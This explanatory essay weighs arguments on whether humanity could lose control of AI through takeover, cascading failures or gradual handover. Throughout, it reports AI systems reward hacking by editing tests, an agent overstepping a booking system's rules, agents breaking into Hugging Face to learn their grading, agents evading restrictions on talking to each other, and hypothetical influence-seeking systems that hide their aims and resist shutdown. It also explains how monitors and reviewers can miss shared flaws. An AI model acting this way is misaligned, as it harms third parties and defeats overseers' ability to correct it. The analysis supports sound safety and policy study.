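# Will humanity lose control of the AI systems it builds? The case for and against a gradual loss of control

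## What losing control of AI means

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop AI systems that matter to them. Researchers, companies and governments use the phrase for events of very different size, from a program that escapes a test environment for a weekend to a future in which humanity has no say in its own affairs. People disagree about how likely loss of control is partly because they have different events in mind.

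Some people expect AI failures to remain like industrial accidents, harmful but containable. Others expect some failures to become catastrophic as AI systems grow more capable. A third view is that humanity could lose control without any system failing, if people gradually hand it over to systems that work as designed.

### Agents, misalignment and reward hacking

Until recently most people met AI as a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits for the next one. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or other software. If someone asks about flights to Lisbon, a chatbot lists them, while an agent may compare prices, fill in the forms and buy a ticket. In Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University,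 says the defining feature of agents is that they keep working after the human steps away. Their errors can therefore reach beyond a single conversation, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* also notes.

An AI system is misaligned when the outcomes it works toward differ from those its developers or users want. Anadolu reports that an Australian man used an AI agent to get a place in a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move its user up the waiting list. It completed the task, but the request had not spelled out the limits that a human assistant would have taken for granted.

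Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. They then train the model further by having it attempt many tasks, scoring each attempt, and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the task is to write a program and the score is the number of automatic tests the program passes. The model can earn a high score by writing correct code or by editing the tests so that any code passes. If the scoring procedure doesn't detect the edits, training makes the model more likely to cheat this way again. In one of its technical reports, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations.

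Researchers respond to such behaviour in two ways. Alignment researchers try to make a system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Others work on external control and security, trying to limit what the system can access and do, whatever its goals.

### What control requires

The definition at the head of this section follows *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the first thematic brief of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025. The press release describes a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The word "reliably" matters because an operator who stops an agent once, after some days and with some luck, has not shown that the next attempt will succeed.

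In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing on losing control of AI doesn't define control first. They define it, without reference to machines, as people's ability to choose achievable goals that would not come about by themselves, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or the result of a fair lottery, because a player can win but not reliably.

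One of their examples, keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C, illustrates the four things they think control needs. First, a person must be able to set the goal and change it later, such as when the tenants complain. Second, there must be a working control loop, in which a thermostat senses the temperature, a rule determines the response, a heater or cooler carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Third, the equipment needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in 1956 called requisite variety, enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the room. A small radiator can't keep the office warm in a hard winter, however good the thermostat is. Fourth, the goals of the parts must be compatible. An energy-saving timer that shuts the boiler down at four o'clock may work as intended but leave everyone cold.

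Control fails when any of these fails, and Chin and colleagues find that AI contributes to every kind of failure. People set goals they cannot reach when they overestimate an AI tool. Biased facial recognition gives the police bad observations, which damages the sensing step of the loop, and long reliance on AI can erode the human skill that the deciding step depends on. Air Canada's chatbot issued discounts against company policy, which was a failure of goal alignment. Their most instructive example, a failure of variety, shows that an institution can lose some control without any AI system gaining it. AI-generated fake evidence can overwhelm a court, and fake submissions can overwhelm a research journal, until the staff cannot check what comes in.

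In their account, control also depends on who holds it and at what level. This distinction helps make sense of the argument over the incidents of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI lost control of its own test for a time, but no government lost control of its country. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counts such episodes as significant loss of control events, according to the Hindustan Times. Thickstun warns against treating every one of them as evidence of "rogue AI", and says that the science-fiction scenario, in which AI rapidly outgrows human control, has not happened. Both can be right because they are talking about different levels of control.

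Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that, as they accept, it is possible now and has been for a long time. An example of it therefore proves little about catastrophe. Chin and colleagues cite Stix and colleagues (2025), who would judge cases by severity and persistence, and those two measures are closer to what the dispute is about.

### Three routes

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks with separate chains of causes. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Chin cites, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk from AI, where "existential" means that the risk threatens humanity's long-term potential. But the slow cases also differ from each other. Harm can accumulate because systems keep failing, or people can lose influence because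 systems that work well keep taking on more of what people used to do. It is therefore better to distinguish three routes: sudden takeover, accumulating accidents and gradual handover.

In a takeover, AI systems seize power against human resistance, and most accounts imagine this happening fast. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) summarises why some researchers take the possibility seriously. Some AI systems may choose actions that promote a goal. Money, technology and other general-purpose resources help with almost any goal, so such a system may seek them whatever its final goal is, and more of them will usually serve it better than less. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of this argument and partly because he expects people to act on the risk. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's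 main AI agency until 2026, is more worried. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that the Hugging Face incident ran almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences he names are that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

Accidents can accumulate without any AI system seeking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how a local failure can spread. Communications depend on electricity; logistics, finance and emergency services depend on communications; and supplies of food and medicine depend on logistics. A failure lasts longer when it hampers its own repair, as when a communications failure slows the emergency response. By then, switching off the AI system that started it may not help much, because other systems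 and people have already acted on its output.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that connections alone do not cause a cascade. Alternative suppliers, independent operators and emergency procedures can interrupt one. But backups that look separate may depend on the same infrastructure or information and so fail together. AI adds another such danger, correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once from a shared cause, such as a flaw in the model they all run on.

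Humanity could lose control of AI gradually, without anything failing. People and institutions hand decisions to AI systems that seem more capable, cheaper or more reliable, and each choice may be sensible at the time. Together, these choices can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, revise objectives and change the arrangements. Officials might still sign documents but no longer affect their content. This outcome is called gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that it could happen.

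The routes can reinforce one another. Dependence on AI leaves fewer ways to intervene in an accident, and a large accident may speed up a handover. Each route still needs its own evidence. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents capable agents with conflicting goals as one possible route to loss of control, and the July incident as a warning about that route.

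### What people would lose

Bales points out that even if AI systems gain power, it takes a separate argument to show that humans lose it. Discussions of takeover often leave this argument out. Bales also notes that humans losing power can mean three different losses.

Bales starts from power over other people, which is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Being under someone else's power is not always a loss. A good basketball coach sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the team's benefit, and it would be odd to say the coach disempowers the players. Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over others. Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to exercise such power is enough for domination, so a sufficiently strong AI system would dominate people even if it never gave an order. Bales focuses on cases where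 the system does exercise its power.

AI systems incapacitate people if they undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and build meaningful lives. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, whether through democratic consultation or even through the whims of a human dictator.

These losses can occur separately. People could have comfortable homes and full lives but no influence on where civilisation is heading, which would leave them disenfranchised but not incapacitated. A long collapse of power and food supplies would incapacitate millions even if no AI system ruled anybody. Bales devised the three forms to describe takeover, but they apply reasonably well to the slower routes too, and a gradual handover threatens disenfranchisement in particular. He concludes that the most radical forms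 of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and he regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

### Delegation, dependence and permanent loss

Delegation is compatible with control. A firm that lets an AI system draw up its staff rota has delegated the work, but a manager can still overrule a shift or go back to a human planner. If the last employee who knew how to plan a rota leaves, the firm comes to depend on the system. This weakens its position, though it can still hire and train a replacement. The firm loses control when it can neither reliably correct the rota nor do without the system. Even then, the loss may last only until it finds another supplier.

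Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction for humanity as a whole. Meaningful agency, as they use the term, requires that people have the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component.

For disempowerment to be permanent, their test has two parts: people have lost that influence, and no realistic means of restoring it remains or will return. Dependence, temporary delegation and a finite interruption of control all fall short. (The test is for permanent disempowerment. Loss of control in the UN panel's sense can be temporary.)

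Two quantities keep the parts of the test separate. H(t), on a scale from 0 to 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time t. Q stands for the chance that they avoid permanent loss, given some hazardous process F that involves AI:

Q = 1 − P(permanent loss of agency | F)

H and Q can move in different directions. During a week-long failure of a government's AI systems, H may be low and Q high, since everyone expects the service to come back. A ministry that still overrules its AI systems but is dismissing everyone who could do the work without them has a high H and a falling Q. Sienicki and Sienicki do not measure either quantity, and they say that the scale for H is uncalibrated. The notation is useful mainly because it helps readers avoid mistaking a statement about the present for one about the future.

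They also hold that a claim of permanence has to explain why every realistic way for people to regain their influence will stay closed. It is not enough to show that people have not regained it by some date. This standard of proof is sensible but hard to act on, because by the time anyone could fully meet it, it would be too late to do anything. To get a warning in time, people would have to monitor the ways of regaining influence while they are still open.

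Sienicki and Sienicki define the gap between AI capability and human control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what AI systems do. Neither term has an agreed unit. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards against losing control may have capacity to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

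### Five conditions for tolerable failure

The dispute is easier to follow as a disagreement over five conditions that must hold for AI failures to stay tolerable. The list organizes the arguments and doesn't come from any single author. Although the conditions concern failures, a gradual handover to AI also makes them harder to meet, because people who no longer do the work may not notice a mistake or know how to undo it.

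1. Any one failure can do only a bounded amount of harm, small enough for society to absorb.
2. Failures are independent, so that an error in one system does not arrive together with the same error in thousands of others.
3. People detect a failure while there is still time to act on it.
4. People can reverse the effects of a failure, or replace the system that caused it.
5. Correction keeps pace with capability, so that the means of finding and fixing failures improve at least as fast as the systems that produce them.

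## The argument that AI failures would stay tolerable

People who expect AI failures to stay tolerable may still expect them to be common. Cars and power grids fail somewhere every day, and societies put up with it because most failures do limited damage and engineers learn from them. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades to arrive, and they think people can and should remain in control of it. They present this as the median outcome and put no probability on it.

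### A sum with a million agents

As an invented example of what tolerable failure could look like, suppose companies run one million AI agents, each agent does 1,000 tasks a year, and one task in a million causes $10,000 in harm.

1,000,000 agents × 1,000 tasks × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 harmful failures a year

1,000 failures × $10,000 = $10 million a year

The damage comes to one cent per task when spread over a billion tasks, and companies could easily insure against that. The total is the same whether the failures come from misalignment or ordinary bugs.

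The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the five conditions hold. A cost of $10,000 per failure is realistic only if harm is bounded, somebody notices each failure before the damage grows, and the victim can repair the damage or accept money for it. A fixed failure rate is realistic only if correction keeps pace with capability. With ten times as many agents, the rate would have to fall to a tenth of its current level for the total cost to stay at $10 million.

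The long-run average cost is $10 million a year whether or not the failures share a cause, but the cost in any given year is predictable only if the failures are independent. Independent failures would number between about 940 and 1,060 in roughly 19 years out of 20. If all the agents run on one flawed model, the same average could come from many years with few failures and one disastrous year.

Optimists still need reasons to expect that real failures will behave like the ones in the example, because the calculation alone doesn't show this.

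### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor start by observing that AI reaches the world in stages, each with its own speed. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and wider use may have to wait for changes in how organisations work, in social norms and in the law. The slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly without speeding up the later stages much.

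AI adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions of their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

One reason for the caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. The case shows why hospitals should be slow to adopt such tools, but they were already using this one when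 it failed.

Less dangerous work changes slowly too. Paul David's history of electrification found that productivity gains took nearly 40 years to show after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Learning from experience also takes longer outside a computer. The program AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and refining the technology, but it took over two decades because developers couldn't safely expand each round of driving as quickly.

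Critics can point to how quickly hundreds of millions of people got access to chatbots. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology doesn't mean using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly. Narayanan repeated in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he expects the transformation to take decades.

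If they are right, a faulty application will usually reach a small number of users first, which leaves time to find and fix the fault. That supports the conditions about detection and correction, but it is weaker evidence that harm is bounded, because a single system in a critical role can do great damage even when few people use anything like it.

### Keeping control without relying on alignment

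Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared route to loss of control as two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment. Then that power leads to loss of control. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on the first step, by keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

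Proponents of this argument favour methods between full autonomy and human approval of every action. Requiring constant approval would remove most of the benefit of automation, so reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose out to a less careful rival. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitors can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and automatic circuit breakers can halt it at a set threshold. The security principle of least privilege gives each system access only to what its task requires. An agent that orders supplies for a hospital, for instance, could have a spending limit, no access to patient records and a delay before large orders go out, so that staff can cancel them.

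Companies also have a commercial reason to keep AI under control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where they believe differences in safety contributed to differences in commercial success. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also discuss social media, where market pressure did not produce the same result. Everyone can see whose car crashed, but even researchers struggle to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed its users. The commercial argument is therefore much stronger for failures that are visible and easy to trace.

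Their case for control also relies on a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They say control is more tractable if this is true. If it is false, the people overseeing AI systems would become a weak point.

They have since become less confident. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. A year later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) called the control of AI agents an unsolved problem. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, provided that companies invest enough in research, usable tools and the organisational changes needed to get the tools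 adopted.

### Accidents and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor make the organisations that develop and deploy AI responsible for preventing accidents, with safety regulation where market incentives fall short. They say this could go wrong if competitors race to deploy unsafe systems, although they think regulators of particular industries know how to handle such races. (They leave military AI out of their analysis.) It could also go wrong if a company becomes so large that its failure harms everyone, for example if a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device causes catastrophic data loss. They think the underlying problem in that case is the concentration of power, and the remedy is to decentralise.

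Narayanan and Kapoor treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, and they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out, which is different from saying that the risk is small. They think it is similar to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements could settle which.

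Their main reason for doubt is that organisations give an AI system consequential decisions only after it has done well in less critical settings, where a system without common sense would fail. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a much earlier case, in which someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

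This works well against clumsy systems but less well against deceptive ones, which behave well during tests and misbehave once they have more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add further layers of protection outside the model. How far developers can rely on these defenses depends on whether inspection methods improve as quickly as the models.

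The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another weakness. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe it, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked the company to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Testing is supposed to catch bad behaviour before it does harm, but this harm happened during the test. In 2025 the two expected agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. They now say they underestimated how quickly abilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are.

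### Learning from failures

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in 2024. He compared demands to solve the control of superhuman AI at once with asking people in 1925 to make long-haul jet travel safe, which nobody could have done because the turbojet did not exist yet. Engineers made jets safe through decades of careful refinement, with no single recipe, and LeCun expects AI to follow the same path. On this view, researchers can't do much useful safety work on a machine before anyone knows its design.

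The comparison with aviation is persuasive about how engineers learn, but it assumes that AI failures will be visible and survivable enough to learn from. After a crash, investigators can recover the wreckage, airlines can ground that model of plane, and the rest of the world carries on. Whether AI failures will be like that is the question in dispute, so the comparison can't answer it.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined that question in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that the classic arguments for AI catastrophe rely heavily on one system jumping suddenly from unremarkable to vastly more capable than everyone else, before anyone can respond, and that they do too little to justify this assumption. If progress is more gradual, people should see smaller versions of the same problems first. He also questioned whether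 a system's capabilities develop as separately from its goals as those arguments suggest. Developers who want a useful system have to get its behaviour roughly right as they build it, since they can't use one that excels at the wrong task. Garfinkel still thought the risks deserved more work, but he questioned how much confidence the arguments could support.

Others have attacked the idea of a sudden jump by pointing to its origins. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* traces today's debate to 1990s science fiction, especially the writer Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", a moment when AI would leap from human-level to superhuman intelligence. That history may explain why the idea is familiar, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

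Garfinkel's criticism also has less force against some recent arguments. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out the view behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, alongside Narayanan and Kapoor's. The *AI 2027* view is that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI systems automate AI research. Even without a sudden jump, people might see every intermediate stage and still have too little time to act on any of them.

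Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their 2025 guide that faster AI research would not remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, because a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

For now, Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support the gradual picture. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence that some warnings come early, but nobody can count the agents that hid their traces well. A warning also helps only if companies change what they do, and it will take longer to judge whether they have.

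### Many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report by the engineer Eric Drexler, gives another reason to expect bounded harm. Drexler thought that advanced AI could arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a particular job with limited resources and time, whereas many accounts of takeover imagine one system pursuing one goal across the whole world. One service might design a circuit while another tests the design. Such services could even do AI research, so rapid progress would not require a single agent with its own goals. People could also use separate services to check one another, so they would not have to trust any one service completely.

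This is an attractive way to build AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that companies will be constantly tempted to hand a whole job to AI "end-to-end", because each handover between systems takes human time. Handing over the whole job makes the work harder to follow and control. They expect the resulting safety risks to discourage companies from going too far.

Boundaries between AI systems may also fail in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents under evaluation that used an old wiki website to communicate with each other despite restrictions meant to prevent it. Drexler's arrangement depends on keeping services separate where it matters. If a service that checks designs can coordinate with the one that produces them, its checks are worth little. Someone has to enforce the separation from outside, which brings back the problem of control.

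### AI systems as defenders

Better AI can also help the people who defend against it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in cybersecurity it often favours defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and repair them before an attacker arrives. Google, for example, added language models to its tools for fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program many unusual inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that developers could undermine this advantage by training their models to refuse such work, because legitimate defenders would lose the help while determined attackers would train their own models.

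Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports both the hope and the warning. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the company said it relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intruder. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models against the attack and had to turn to Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools.

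AI-assisted detection worked, though not immediately. The attackers took thousands of actions over several days after they got in (Fortune, 2026). One successful defence also doesn't show which side will have the advantage as models improve. Kapoor and Narayanan now consider it plausible that more capable agents will tip the balance towards attackers, and they call for urgent investment in defence. If the attacking and defending systems run on the same or similar models, the defender may also overlook a flaw that the attacker doesn't recognise as harmful.

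### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they want policies that help across many possible futures. They call this approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage it does. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

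Narayanan and Kapoor also want many organisations to have access to powerful AI, and they oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to restrict it to a few. Relying on a few models makes it more likely that many systems will fail in the same way, much as the dominance of Microsoft Windows helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. A wider choice of models would make failures more independent and faulty systems easier to replace. They admit that releasing models openly might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. They recommend doing so cautiously for now, while preparing to change course.

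Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives similar advice. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than alarmed people suppose. Both writers have spent their careers on other technologies, have long criticized catastrophic predictions about the environment, and claim no special expertise in AI. They recommend examining each supposed path to disaster closely. Past false alarms are a good reason to do that but can't rule out a particular path.

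Resilience also depends on finding out about failures, and current reporting rules are weak. LawAI, which studies the law on AI, looked at state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds of incident the laws cover require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI found it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in qualified. Such a system can miss the small failures that engineers are supposed to learn from.

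### Use inside the developer

Slow adoption protects people only if the danger comes from adoption. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and those models may be more capable than anything their customers have. In Fortune, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this internal use an enormous blind spot in policy. The break-in at Hugging Face resulted from such use, so it did not depend on how many hospitals or law firms had adopted AI. Toner adds that the public knows about the attack only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

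The incident also doesn't fit the calculation with a million agents well. Hundreds of agents were enough to cause it, and a failure rate measured on released products might be a poor guide to how a model still in testing behaves. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

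Optimists can still reasonably reply that internal use should be the easiest kind to supervise. The developer runs the computers, can record what its agents do and employs the people who know the model best. It can also switch a model off without interrupting a customer's business. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. If so, the cause was neglect of existing methods. They propose making AI companies liable for what their agents do and setting standards for how those companies govern themselves.

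That reply shows that a developer can supervise its models, but not that it will. Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained the intruder itself. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from IAPS, a policy institute that wants rules for internal use, cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to something like this. The Institute for Security and Technology had already run two exercises in 2025 in which participants worked through a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and it concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do. Exercises are weaker evidence than real events, but these pointed to the problem about a year in advance. For models in internal use, keeping failures tolerable depends heavily on the diligence of a few companies, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

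## The argument that growing capability makes failures catastrophic

The argument for catastrophe concerns the few AI failures whose harm depends on what the system can do. People who fear catastrophe can agree with optimists that AI systems may go wrong no more often in ten years than they do now, and that nearly all their mistakes may still do little harm. As systems improve and people give them more access, each of the five conditions for tolerable failure becomes harder to meet.

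### One failure in a thousand

In the example with a million agents, there were 1,000 harmful failures a year, costing $10,000 each. Suppose the agents become more capable and fail just as often, but one failure in 1,000 now costs $10 billion.

999 × $10,000 + 1 × $10 billion ≈ $10 billion a year

The expected yearly loss has risen about a thousandfold, from $10 million to about $10 billion. Over a billion tasks, that is an increase from one cent to roughly ten dollars per task. Yet the typical failure still costs $10,000, and a company that tracked only how often its agents failed would see no change.

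A few years of loss records might not reveal the change either. If expensive failures are independent and average one a year, about 37% of years pass without any. Rarer and larger disasters are even harder to detect. If one failure in 100,000 costs $1 trillion, the expected loss is again about $10 billion a year, but about 99 years in 100 pass without such a disaster.

Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, so one billionaire can change the average of a whole town. Such losses are often modeled with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare, so the biggest ones add little to the expected total. If α is 1, each tenfold range of loss sizes adds the same amount to that total. If α is below 1, each range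 adds more than the one before, and the expected loss depends mostly on how large a loss can possibly get. Nobody has measured α for AI failures, and a short record would be a poor basis for estimating it because it probably leaves out the rare events that matter most.

The numbers in the example are invented, so the argument still needs a reason why more capable systems would do more harm when they fail. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on the access people give a system. An agent with an email account can do the harm that email allows. If it can also open cloud-computing accounts and manage passwords, it can acquire computers for itself or widen its own permissions. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they recommend giving each system the least access its task requires. But they expect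 owners to loosen these limits as systems become more capable, because they can earn more by doing so.

"Catastrophic" covers a wide range of outcomes. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. The literature most often describes what they call bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. They reserve "strict" loss of control for outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction. The $10 billion failure in the example is far from that. It shows that a low failure rate can hide a large risk, but not that humanity would lose control.

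### Copies of one model

Separate failures can also become one large failure if the agents share a flaw. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that makes all one million agents fail once, at $10,000 each, and that they never fail otherwise. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes from a single event that costs $10 billion. The actual loss would probably be higher, because a million victims would compete for the same repair crews and insurers.

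Copies of a model share its flaws exactly, which is rarely true of people who have had the same training. Stix and colleagues give a harmless example from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. Users stumbled on a string of letters that had hardly ever appeared in the models' training data. Someone who asked what the string referred to got an explanation of the word "distribute" instead. Nobody had known about the fault before then, and any copy of the model would have had it too.

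Shared flaws also weaken the checks meant to catch errors. If two independent reviewers each miss one dangerous action in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, it may miss the same actions, in which case the pair is no better than one reviewer. Using different models helps, but developers often train them on similar data with similar methods, so their errors may still overlap.

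Paul Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Developers would then need AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, so people may come to rely more on such checks.

### What screening leaves behind

Engineers make most products safer by finding faults and removing them. This works less well when some faults are much harder to find than others. A model might have 1,000 ways of misbehaving, of which 990 are easy to find and ten are hidden. If testing removes 99% of the easy ones and none of the hidden ones, about 20 remain, a fall of 98%, and half of those are hidden. If the hidden ones also cause most of the harm, testing has barely reduced the expected harm, even though every published measure of safety has improved.

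Training can make a model's cheating harder to catch. Penalising a model for cheating makes it less likely to repeat what the graders caught, but subtler cheating that they miss still earns a high score. Christiano says that penalised models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop. Whether a model learns to be honest or to hide its cheating depends on how good the graders are, and they have to keep improving as the model does.

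This is a reason to distrust a falling rate of visible failures, but it is not evidence of hidden ones, since a model with no hidden faults would produce the same record. To find out whether a model has hidden faults, researchers have to use other methods, such as examining the inside of the model or giving it a chance to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved.

### Influence-seeking systems

*What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes how hidden faults could lead to a takeover. The first half covers a slow loss of control from pursuing targets that are easy to measure. The second half covers AI systems that seek influence, meaning power over the world in general, including over armies.

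In Christiano's account, training searches through an enormous number of possible programs and keeps whatever scores well. Some of those programs may pursue influence, and they have a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour gets them deployed. Nobody has to intend this, and he compares it with evolution, in which living things came to strive for survival and expansion because those that did so left more descendants. He expects developers to end up with some influence-seeking programs unless they can recognise and remove them.

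Institutions then give these systems work in law, medicine, industry and the military. Some fail blatantly; an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources and resist shutdown. People fix these small and medium-sized failures, and automation continues to spread. During this period an influence-seeking system does best by cooperating, since people can replace any system that misbehaves.

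Christiano argues that automation will eventually go so far that society could not recover if many systems failed together. In his scenario, a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then puts the systems under conditions they never met in training. Some fail and disrupt others, and people depend more than ever on the ones that still work. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain by cooperating. People lose control quite suddenly, even though capability grew gradually, because by the time the crisis passes several of these systems hold too much influence for anyone to remove them.

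In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would miss how violent this ending could be, since it leaves AI systems in control of armed force. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second half. But he thought the failure would come well before machines could defeat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to fail. For example, military leaders might find that nothing obeys their orders.

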